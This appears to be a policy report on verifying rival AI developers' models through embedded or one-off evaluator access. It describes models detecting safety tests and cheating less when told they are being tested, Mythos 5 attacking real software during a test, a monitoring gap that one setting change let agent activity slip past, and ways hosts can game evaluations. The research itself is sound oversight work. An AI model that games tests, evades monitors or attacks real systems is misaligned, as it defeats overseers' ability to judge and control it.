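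Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat the scoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, but can't publish results about internal-only models. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will report what it requested and what was refused. Transluce accepts no payment, controls its report's conclusions, and can take a complaint to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Those terms satisfy several of the forum's conditions, but the access doesn't, and Transluce itself says it is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

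That statement strongly supports the critics, since it comes from an organisation that signed one of the agreements. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR also reports that Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose a refusal to confirm.

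OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible but says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He still welcomes them as voluntary work with credible partners.

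Both descriptions seem fair. METR and Apollo will see checkpoints and training records that outside testers have rarely seen, and these may be enough to answer their own questions. But an evaluator is most likely to discover an undeclared model through an unplanned conversation or an internal message. OpenAI's terms restrict unplanned conversations and apparently rule out access to internal messages. These limits would matter more to a suspicious foreign government than to a safety researcher.

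| Assessment | Dates | Size and length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Monitoring of internal AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | July and August 2026 | Six days on site, two planned | The Hugging Face incident |
| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Six people, after a promise of ongoing access | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
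| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Attempts by models to undermine control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | From early December 2026 | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Four of the five arrangements have an end date, and only METR's October arrangement resembles the standing access a visiting state would want. The findings so far are good evidence that deep access reveals problems that remote tests miss, but much weaker evidence that staying for years is more useful than returning every few months, because no evaluator has stayed long enough to compare the two.

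### Access for governments

Governments have had a looser form of repeated access for longer. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since been renamed CAISSI. OpenAI has worked with both the American and British institutes. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates.

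These relationships cover successive models, but *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that CAISI, METR and Apollo all lacked the time and access for rigorous testing. Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 also showed that a company can leave a model out of such a relationship when its own government asks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has described a more systematic approach. It would test a model when the model passes the previous best during training, and again after significant updates such as new tools, longer inputs or specialised training. It would also test after outside advances, such as the release of better software for running AI agents. These last tests don't depend on the host announcing a change, because the host may have changed nothing. A visiting state's evaluators could run them too, if they still had access to the model.

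American states have begun to require regular information from developers. Charnock and colleagues note that California requires developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Both measures produce regular documents for a home authority, but neither gives it evaluators inside the company.

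The SAFE AI Act, a bill drafted in Congress, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would work for the US government, so the Chinese government would learn their findings only if the US government chose to share them.

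## How could the host or the model game each arrangement?

Under either arrangement, the host controls much of what evaluators see and so can limit what they report. The model can also mislead them by behaving differently when it detects a test, whether or not the host intends this.

### What a host can do in a one-off test

The host can time tests to its advantage. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission a review when they expect favourable findings than when their systems most need one. A foreign state invited three times in two years doesn't know which models the host used between visits.

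Choosing the version has a similar effect. Suppose a host has five candidate checkpoints with the same serious fault, and each has a 30% chance of being one on which a short test would miss it. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one candidate would pass is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

A host could privately run the test on several candidate models, present the one that does best, and then use a different one. An honest developer also picks its best candidate for release, but it uses the version it presented.

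A fixed date gives the host time to prepare. Charnock and colleagues mention that a host could select documents and influence how staff behave. Some preparation is legitimate. If the host learns that the visitors worry about cyberattacks and trains the model to refuse requests for help with them, the model becomes safer for ordinary users. But it may be just as able to carry out an attack for someone who can remove the refusals.

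The host also sets the working conditions, and a slow connection or a missing tool can make a strong model look weak. It may control the report too. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that lets a developer block publication of the findings and disclose only the purpose and dates of the review. A visiting state that relied on published reports by evaluators it trusts would then see fewer bad results than those evaluators had found. After the evaluators leave, the host can change the model without breaking the agreement, because a one-off agreement covers only the version they tested.

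### What longer access removes, leaves and creates

| Way to game | One-off test | Standing access |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a favourable date | Easy | Hard, if the evaluators or agreed events set the dates |
| Presenting an unusually safe version | Easy, unless the evaluators choose the version | Harder, because they also see the versions before and after it |
| Preparing staff and documents | Needed for a few weeks | Needed all year |
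| Changing the model afterwards | Nothing prevents it | Evaluators can test again, if they learn of the change |
| Withholding notice of a change | The host owes no notice | A main weakness |
| Working at sites the evaluators never see | Possible | Still possible, though staff or records may give it away |
| Learning the evaluators' methods | Limited to one test | Easier with every test |
| Winning the evaluators' sympathy | Little time for it | A risk that grows over months and years |

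Longer access helps most against gaming that relies on timing or on changing the model after a test. It also makes deception harder to sustain. Suppose 50 employees know that the host is hiding something, and each has a 1% chance per year of telling an evaluator who is on site. If evaluators stay for one week, the chance that somebody tells them is about 1%. Over a full year it is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The chance would be much lower in a country that severely punishes such disclosures.

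Standing access also makes surprise checks more practical. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may need time to vet visitors, prepare their devices and arrange supervision, which makes it hard to admit strangers without warning. Evaluators who already work on site have completed these steps, so they can ask to see a system at a few hours' notice.

Even with standing access, evaluators depend on the host to report most changes. Evaluators allowed to work in one company's offices can't see a project in another building or a government laboratory. They might notice indirect signs, such as an engineer who has moved to work that nobody will discuss, but only with luck. A host that runs a different model from the one it declares is a separate problem, which calls for the fingerprints and hardware checks discussed earlier.

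Longer access also creates new openings. If evaluators run their tests on the host's machines, the host may learn what the tests contain. Suppose they have 200 secret tasks and draw 40 at random for each test. After five tests, the host will on average have seen

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67, or 67%

of the collection, and after ten tests 89%. The evaluators therefore have to keep writing new tasks, or run them where the host can't record them.

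Charnock and colleagues expect that some employees may censor themselves around evaluators, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't observe. The evaluators may soften their findings if they come to like their hosts or hope to work for them. Rotating evaluators regularly and requiring them to wait before taking a job with the developer reduce these risks, but each new evaluator has to learn the host's systems from the beginning.

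### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A manufacturer can also build the gaming into the product, as Volkswagen did. Software in its diesel cars detected the official laboratory test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls properly during it. On the road the controls did much less, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Those sold in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year, passed their official tests for years.

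The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hoped to show that diesel cars built for America's strict emissions limits were clean in everyday driving. It paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board. Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

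The team published its results in May 2014, but a gap between laboratory and road emissions didn't prove cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and still found too much pollution. American regulators then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation, and in September 2015, more than a year after the results were published, Volkswagen admitted cheating.

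European officials had known since about 2011 that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and the EU was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke. From September 2017, new models had to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment, and from September 2019 the rule covered all new cars. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to test vehicles after approval, once they are on the market, at a rate of at least one for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year. The European Commission can run its own checks, order recalls, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

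A visiting state can copy only part of this. The West Virginia team didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars, whereas every question to a closed model passes through the host's systems. If only the host's staff use a model, outsiders have no independent way to test it. EU authorities can also compel a manufacturer to explain a bad result, and a foreign government would need its agreement to grant that right.

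### Models that recognise a test

A model can learn to recognise a test without anyone planning it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do that. Apollo Research attributes this evaluation awareness to models' growing general ability to reason about their circumstances, which also helps them with ordinary tasks. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so American evaluators visiting a Chinese host would face the problem too.

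*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK institute AISI on 2 December, says that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

That figure doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result, but it leaves evaluators with very few runs for comparison. In 1,000 runs, only about 40 would lack any sign that the model had considered whether it was in a test. Even if none of those 40 showed a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 7%, too high to reassure anyone about sabotage. The model may have suspected a test in some of those 40 as well. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of an earlier model, Mythos Preview,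 which wrote that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time but showed internal signs of thinking so 6.5% of the time.

Several experiments suggest that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, conclude that models' awareness of tests has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations.

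Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness inside its newer models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In 43% of the transcripts from automated audits, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A visiting state would want to know both. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

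A small outside experiment suggests how a model could game one kind of test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

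By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real work. In both settings, the models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test made a large one. The correct purpose and a false purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for models that often guessed the purpose wrongly.

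The two results may be compatible. The sentence in peralice's experiment described what the benchmark measured, so it revealed much of the test's purpose as well as its existence. If a model's guess about the purpose matters most, evaluators gain more by keeping the purpose secret than by trying to disguise the test. Keeping it secret is hard in a hosted test, because the host will usually want to know what the evaluators are looking for before letting them in.

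A model's awareness of being tested casts most doubt on clean results, but a host may also use it to explain away a bad one by saying the model knew its targets weren't real. The UK institute examined that excuse after Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a cyber test in July. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning says the setting is simulated. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest, however, that the rate of such behaviour in a test may not match the rate in use.

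Repeating the same tests for more weeks does little to prevent gaming, because a model that can recognise a test in the first week can still recognise it in the fortieth. Longer access helps only if evaluators use it to gather other kinds of evidence.

### Records of use and earlier checkpoints

Records of ordinary use are the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road, because the model produced them while doing real work. Evaluators can search them for misbehaviour after a model's release, or use them to build more natural tests of a new model before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried the second approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted the replies that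 showed each kind of misbehaviour.

The replayed conversations looked much less like tests. When asked to classify material, GPT-5.2 labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.12% of replayed use and 5.38% of real use. Replays also gave better forecasts than a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between models, replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts in 7.

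But one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common after release as the replays had predicted, mainly because the replay set-up didn't match the real service closely enough. Replays can also miss rare failures. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. And a replay can't show how people will use an ability the earlier model lacked.

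A one-off team could use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent records. That is accurate enough to learn something about a chatbot, but WildChat contains few of the long tasks involving tools that worry governments most.

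For such work, OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its own staff's programming sessions, using a second AI model to simulate the tools and services that the tested model tried to use. When the second model also had the original conversation, the code as it was then and records of past tool responses, among other aids, an AI judge could hardly tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. Such replays are probably the best available way to study a model that the public never uses, but evaluators could run them only with deep access to the host's systems. A dishonest host could still hand over incomplete records, so the evaluators should choose the sample themselves and check it against logs from other systems.

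Evaluators can also learn from earlier checkpoints. Written references to tests became much more common in o3 during one stage of its training, so evaluators with a version from before that stage can study behaviour that is less affected by awareness of being tested. They can't assume that the finished model behaves the same way. Charnock and colleagues suggest searching the developer's own test records for a worrying tendency that rises during training and then drops sharply. The drop could mean that training removed the tendency or that the model stopped showing it, and examining the training tasks from that period could help evaluators decide which.

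A host could also supply early checkpoints in a one-off test, so this advantage comes more from the depth of access than from its length. But records of the tested model in use don't exist until people start using it, which may be after the evaluators have left.

### What a pass should do to a suspicious state

Suppose a visiting state thinks there is a 50% chance that a host is honest, meaning that its declared models are the ones it uses and behave as it says. All the figures here are invented. Honest hosts pass an examination 95% of the time and fail the rest because of misunderstandings or harmless faults. Cheating hosts pass a scheduled test 80% of the time. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the host is honest as

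(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875, or about 54%.

The state has learned almost nothing, because cheats pass nearly as often as honest hosts do. If standing access cuts the cheats' pass rate to 30%, the result is

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.475 / 0.625 = 76%.

The improvement comes entirely from cheats passing less often. The table varies their pass rate and adds a more hostile state that initially sees a 20% chance that the host is honest.

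| Chance that a cheating host passes | Belief after a pass, starting from 50% | Belief after a pass, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 54% | 23% |
| 60% | 61% | 28% |
| 30% | 76% | 44% |
| 10% | 90% | 70% |

Even if cheats passed only 30% of the time, the hostile state would think a host that passed was probably dishonest. A failure would be stronger evidence than a pass. A state that initially saw a 50% chance that the host was honest would lower it to 20% after a failed scheduled test and to about 7% after a failure under standing access.

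Five passes on the scheduled test would raise belief that the host is honest from 50% to about 70% if the results were independent. But a host that has found a way to cheat on the test once can probably use it again, so repeated passes are weaker evidence than that figure implies. In the extreme case, later passes add nothing to the first. Standing access also gives evaluators more time to find faults unrelated to cheating, which could make honest hosts fail more often. If honest hosts passed only 70% of the time under standing access, and cheats still passed 30% of the time, a pass would raise belief to 70%, not 76%.

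The calculation covers only the host's honesty. An honest host could still pass with a model that behaves well because it detects the test, so the state needs to estimate that risk separately.

Nobody has measured how often a cheating host would pass either kind of examination. The nearest evidence is about models. Charnock and colleagues describe "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations didn't detect severe misalignment in it. This is one failure by one set of tests, and Anthropic disclosed the problem itself. Friendly governments could roughly estimate the rate for hosts by asking a developer to hide a known fault and counting how often evaluators found it, although a volunteer would probably try less hard than a state with a real secret.

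## What does each cost the host, and would it admit a rival's evaluators?

Standing access makes cheating harder than a one-off test does, but the host has to decide whether it can accept either. Hosting takes up staff and computing power, can delay a release, and exposes the company to lawsuits, leaks and theft. Some of these burdens come from setting up an arrangement, so the host bears them again with each one-off test. Others last as long as the evaluators have access.

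### What hosting costs with any evaluator

| Cost | Set-up, repeated for each separate test | Running cost of standing access |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Negotiating terms, vetting visitors, preparing accounts and devices, explaining the systems | Supervision, interviews, finding documents, checking reports for secrets |
| Computing | Preparing a version with fewer filters, then the test runs | Test runs on each new version, and AI agents to search the records |
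| Delay to release | Up to the whole test window, if the release has to wait | Little, if testing runs alongside training |
| Legal exposure | Terms on liability, secrecy and publication | A growing store of records that a court could demand |
| Leaked methods | What visitors learn about one model | What they learn about successive models and the pace of progress |
| Security | Preparing a room or a connection | Guarding it and watching for misuse |

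Developers have published very little about what hosting costs them. The known figures mostly describe the evaluators' side. For example, METR spent three weeks at Anthropic with one person, and six days at OpenAI with Redwood Research. The $400,000 of computing credit used in the OpenAI investigation is the closest figure to a price for any item in the table. We have no comparable figures for the hosts' staff hours, legal fees or losses from delay.

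Charnock and colleagues expect an embedded assessment to draw on a developer's engineering, security, legal and management staff throughout. Much of the preparation resembles what a company does for any new employee, and a standard contract and a single liaison officer can reduce this work. Preparing documents takes more work, because staff must remove personal data and unrelated secrets before evaluators read them. Tests on live systems can also set off false alarms or interrupt real work. The host can label the evaluators' activity so that staff ignore the alerts it triggers, but then nobody learns how staff would respond to a real one.

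Delay could easily cost more than all the staff time. If a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a week (an invented figure), holding it back for a four-week test would cost $80 million. This helps explain why developers have offered such short testing windows. Evaluators with standing access can test checkpoints while training continues, so the release doesn't have to wait for them. Surprise inspections could still delay a release, because the host might have to pause or alter a large training run at short notice.

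A candid report can also become evidence against the host. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that refuses all evaluators has no such report to hand over, so voluntary schemes can put more careful companies at a disadvantage.

A host should weigh these costs against the incidents that evaluators might prevent. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". If an evaluator had found the weakness first, the visit would probably have saved OpenAI more than it cost. But nobody knows how many such incidents evaluators would prevent in an average year.

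### How many one-off tests cost as much as standing access?

We can compare the staff time in a simple model. Suppose a one-off test takes F staff-weeks to set up and then needs v staff to support it for w weeks, while standing access needs u staff all year. After the first year, when the host has finished setting up standing access, n one-off tests cost more than standing access if

n(F + vw) > 52u

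With invented values of F = 30, v = 3 and w = 4, each one-off test takes 42 staff-weeks. If u = 2.5, standing access takes 130 staff-weeks a year, which is less than four one-off tests would take. A host that expects only one visit a year would save 88 staff-weeks by refusing standing access. But if evaluators tested each of nine releases in a year, about as many as Anthropic made in its two most capable model classes in 2026, one-off tests would take 378 staff-weeks.

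The host can spend less staff time on repeated tests by reusing the same contract, devices and vetted visitors. If that cuts F to 10, each test takes 22 staff-weeks, and standing access takes less staff time only at six or more tests a year. At that point, the series of tests resembles standing access in most respects, but the host can still refuse the next test.

### Why a rival's evaluator costs more

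The host can use contracts to limit leaks by a domestic evaluator. An evaluator who passes secrets to a competitor can be sued successfully and lose their career, and a cooling-off period can bar evaluators from joining another developer for about a year. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator under strong restrictions might pose less risk in some respects than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor. These measures don't work well against a rival state, because its evaluators go home to a government that may reward them for what they learned and that the host can't usefully sue.

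Visiting evaluators may also learn how to build a model while learning how to judge it. To find out why a model deceives people, they want to see the practice tasks and rewards used to train it, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. They also pick up tacit knowledge from conversations, such as how engineers improve an agent or which approaches they have abandoned. Knowing that an approach fails could save a competitor months of work.

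Even a model's answers can reveal know-how, because a developer can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation "groundless". An American company that believes the accusation will see several thousand long transcripts with the model's reasoning visible as training data for a competitor. The added risk is small if ordinary customers can already collect similar answers, but larger for an unreleased model or one that normally hides its reasoning.

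A rival's evaluators could also exploit the weaknesses they find. METR's March assessment of Anthropic describes one such weakness. The monitoring covered only activity that the system labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing one setting, which altered the label, let the agent's activity bypass it. METR reported the flaw so that Anthropic could fix it. An evaluator working for a rival government might be under orders to report a few lesser faults and keep a flaw like this for its intelligence service. The host would have trouble telling this from honest work, because spies and careful evaluators would ask for many of the same records on permissions, isolated test environments and network access.

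These risks may outweigh all the ordinary costs. As an invented example, suppose a serious leak would cost a host $1 billion. If a domestic evaluator has a 0.1% chance of causing one in a year, the expected cost is $1 million. If a rival state's evaluator has a 3% chance, it is $30 million. The host's government would add its own estimate of the harm to national security. A one-off test limits the exposure to one model for a few weeks. Standing access would also let the rival follow the host's progress over time, which might interest it more than any single secret.

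Remote access can give attackers a way in if they steal the evaluators' passwords or break into their network. Testing in a supervised room on the host's premises avoids much of this risk, but an evaluator could be an intelligence officer who uses the visit to recruit staff as informants.

### Export controls on both sides

The US Export Administration Regulations treat a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A conversation can count as a release, and so can letting a visitor inspect something that reveals the technology. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, but a visiting government's officials would rarely qualify.

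This rule would not usually cover asking a model questions, because using a product does not normally reveal how the company made it, but it could apply if the answers contained controlled technology. It is much more likely to affect embedded evaluators who read source code or discuss methods with engineers. Before they arrived, the host would have to work out which parts of its technology the regulations controlled for their nationality, and it might need a licence from the Commerce Department. In January 2025 the department also issued a rule controlling the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind that rule. A hosted test is less exposed to such changes because the weights stay where they are.

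China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, in a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). China would ban the export of some technologies and require permission for others. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through an API.

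According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, in the magazine 南风窗 (2026), the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or ranks among the world's ten best. The draft exempts technology that a developer has already made public. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed two trillion parameters, but the exemption covers their open versions. ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds two trillion but is closed, so it gets no exemption. A foreign state would need a hosted test for a closed Chinese model like this one.

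An American team could therefore query ERNIE 5.0 over an API without triggering the proposed controls. It is less clear whether the team could work on site. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* explains that Chinese law defines technology export broadly, to include moving technical secrets or technical services out of the mainland through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. An evaluator who learned a restricted training method in Beijing and took notes home could plausibly count as exporting technology, even if no files crossed the border.

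These laws would mostly stop a company from inviting a foreign government on its own initiative. Either government could approve a visit it wanted, since America's Commerce Department issues licences and China's commerce ministry approves restricted exports. But China also has a stricter, banned category, which includes high-performance AI agents used mainly for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work. These may be the agents a rival fears most, and Beijing would probably have to change the list or write an exception before foreign evaluators could study how they work.

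### What security measures take away from the evaluator

A host can reduce the risk of a visit with measures that many industries already use, but most of these measures also make the visit less informative.

| Safeguard | What the host gains | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Devices owned by the host | Data is harder to copy or remove | Private notes, secret tests and tools it trusts |
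| Escorts | Visitors can't wander or approach staff alone | Candid conversations and chance discoveries |
| Vetting | Known spies and people with conflicts stay out | Time, and some control over who is on the team |
| Logging of all activity | A record of misuse | Secrecy about what it suspects |
| Access only to named systems | Unrelated secrets stay hidden | Much of its chance of noticing an undeclared model |
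| Checking notes before they leave | Secrets stay in the building | Control over its own evidence |
| Samples instead of full records | Nobody can copy the training data in bulk | Rare faults that the sample happens to miss |

Charnock and colleagues support most of these measures, but warn that too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records can damage their independence or credibility. That damage is worse for a visiting state than for a safety organisation that the host trusts. A host that owns the laptop could alter what appears on its screen. The host would also see from the logs which questions the evaluators had not thought to ask.

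Some of this loss is avoidable. The two sides could buy a batch of identical laptops and divide them at random, with the host taking some apart for inspection and the evaluators using the others. Each side could keep its own copy of the access log, and a third party could hold sealed notes in case of a dispute. The visiting state could propose 20 people and let the host reject up to five without giving a reason, so the host could exclude suspected intelligence officers without choosing the team. Both sides would need to trust the procedure rather than each other, though agreeing on it could take months.

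Rivals sometimes inspect each other's secrets under strict rules. Charnock and colleagues point to patent cases in Northern California, where the company that owns the source code provides secured computers on which the other side can read it. Nobody may remove copies, and a log records each inspection. A judge can punish anyone who breaks those rules, but the United States and China have no court that both would obey.

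### Who could hold the access instead?

A rival state need not send its own officials if it trusts someone else to evaluate the models. But hosts tend to be most willing to admit the evaluators a rival would trust least.

| Who holds the access | Why the host might agree | Why a rival might doubt the result |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own government institute | Secrets stay in the country | The government could alter or suppress bad findings |
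| A state allied with the host | Some allies already do this work | The ally depends on the host for access and may share its interests |
| A private evaluator | Several already work with developers | Most are based in the host's country and subject to its laws |
| A joint team from both states | The host's experts can watch the visitors | Little, if its own members see the raw results |
| An international body | No single rival controls it | It would have to recruit skilled, neutral staff and win access |

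The recent history of the American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), makes the first option hard to recommend. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, two former officials said anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

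The centre was already weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. The administration hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the White House might bring it more influence and money. Critics worried that officials could alter or soften its findings to please the industry. Neither report describes anyone changing a finding, but a Chinese official deciding whether to believe the centre could not rule it out.

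Suppression would reduce the value of a pass considerably. In the earlier example, a state that saw a 50% chance that the host was honest raised it to 76% after a pass under standing access, because cheats passed only 30% of the time. Now suppose the government suppresses half of all failures and announces a pass instead. Cheats would then pass 30% + 35% = 65% of the time, and honest hosts 97.5%. After a pass, the chance that the host is honest would be

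0.975 / (0.975 + 0.65) = 60%.

If the institute announced a failure, a rival would still have good reason to believe it, because the host's government would gain little by inventing one. But the institute might not publish its results.

Washington would probably have similar doubts about a Chinese institute. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry between the two countries leaves any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to concerns over intent, access, verification and security. If the American government wanted to rely on Chinese tests, it would ask which agency had run them and whether companies had to cooperate with that agency.

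Britain is the obvious candidate among America's allies because its institute has the skills and years of practice. But China would probably expect Britain to put its alliance first, and the White House has already kept British testers away from one model. A country with close ties to both sides, such as Singapore, would be more believable. It would need skilled evaluators, and each host would have to trust it with secrets that the other badly wants.

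Private evaluators would offer a foreign state more than a government institute that has stopped publishing. METR states in its reports what it could not see, and it has published findings that developers might have preferred to keep private. But the American government could pressure an American organisation such as METR or restrict what it exports. Readers abroad would also have to trust the evaluator's judgement wherever a developer had redacted the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's October report. Few organisations can do this work, and evaluators hosted by one developer are unavailable for other work.

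A joint team is the most direct way to make the findings believable, because each state hears them from its own people. But it also brings back the rival's evaluators and most of the risks that come with them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests a way to reduce those risks. The two states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres, and build another data centre that both had checked and that could run agreed calculations without exposing private data. Evaluators from both sides could then get answers without seeing the weights or the training methods. However, the two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand, so the open-ended investigation that makes embedded evaluators valuable would be much harder.

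An international body might find it easier to start with computing power than with models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to check, since the most advanced AI requires so much of it. Inspectors who count chips learn less about how to build a model than inspectors who read training records, but they also learn less about what the model does.

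### What Chinese and Western researchers propose

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how the two countries could check each other's commitments. The twelve researchers, who come from several countries, including China, argue that verification would give each country more confidence that the other was keeping its promises, and so let the two cooperate on risks that cross borders.

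Shih and colleagues want governments to turn broad aims into claims that somebody can check. "Our models are safe" is too broad for a foreign evaluator to check. "Our staff have not given this model internet access since the March test" is much better, because records or people could show it to be false. (Both examples are ours.) A narrow claim can also make a visit less intrusive for the host, since the evaluators have less reason to look at anything else.

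They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and regard the three as complementary. Hosted tests and embedded evaluators fit most naturally under oversight. Proof-based checks presumably include cryptographic methods such as attestation, and infrastructure-based checks presumably involve the hardware and data centres that AI runs on. If a host can prove which model is running without admitting anyone, visiting evaluators can use their limited access for questions that need human judgement.

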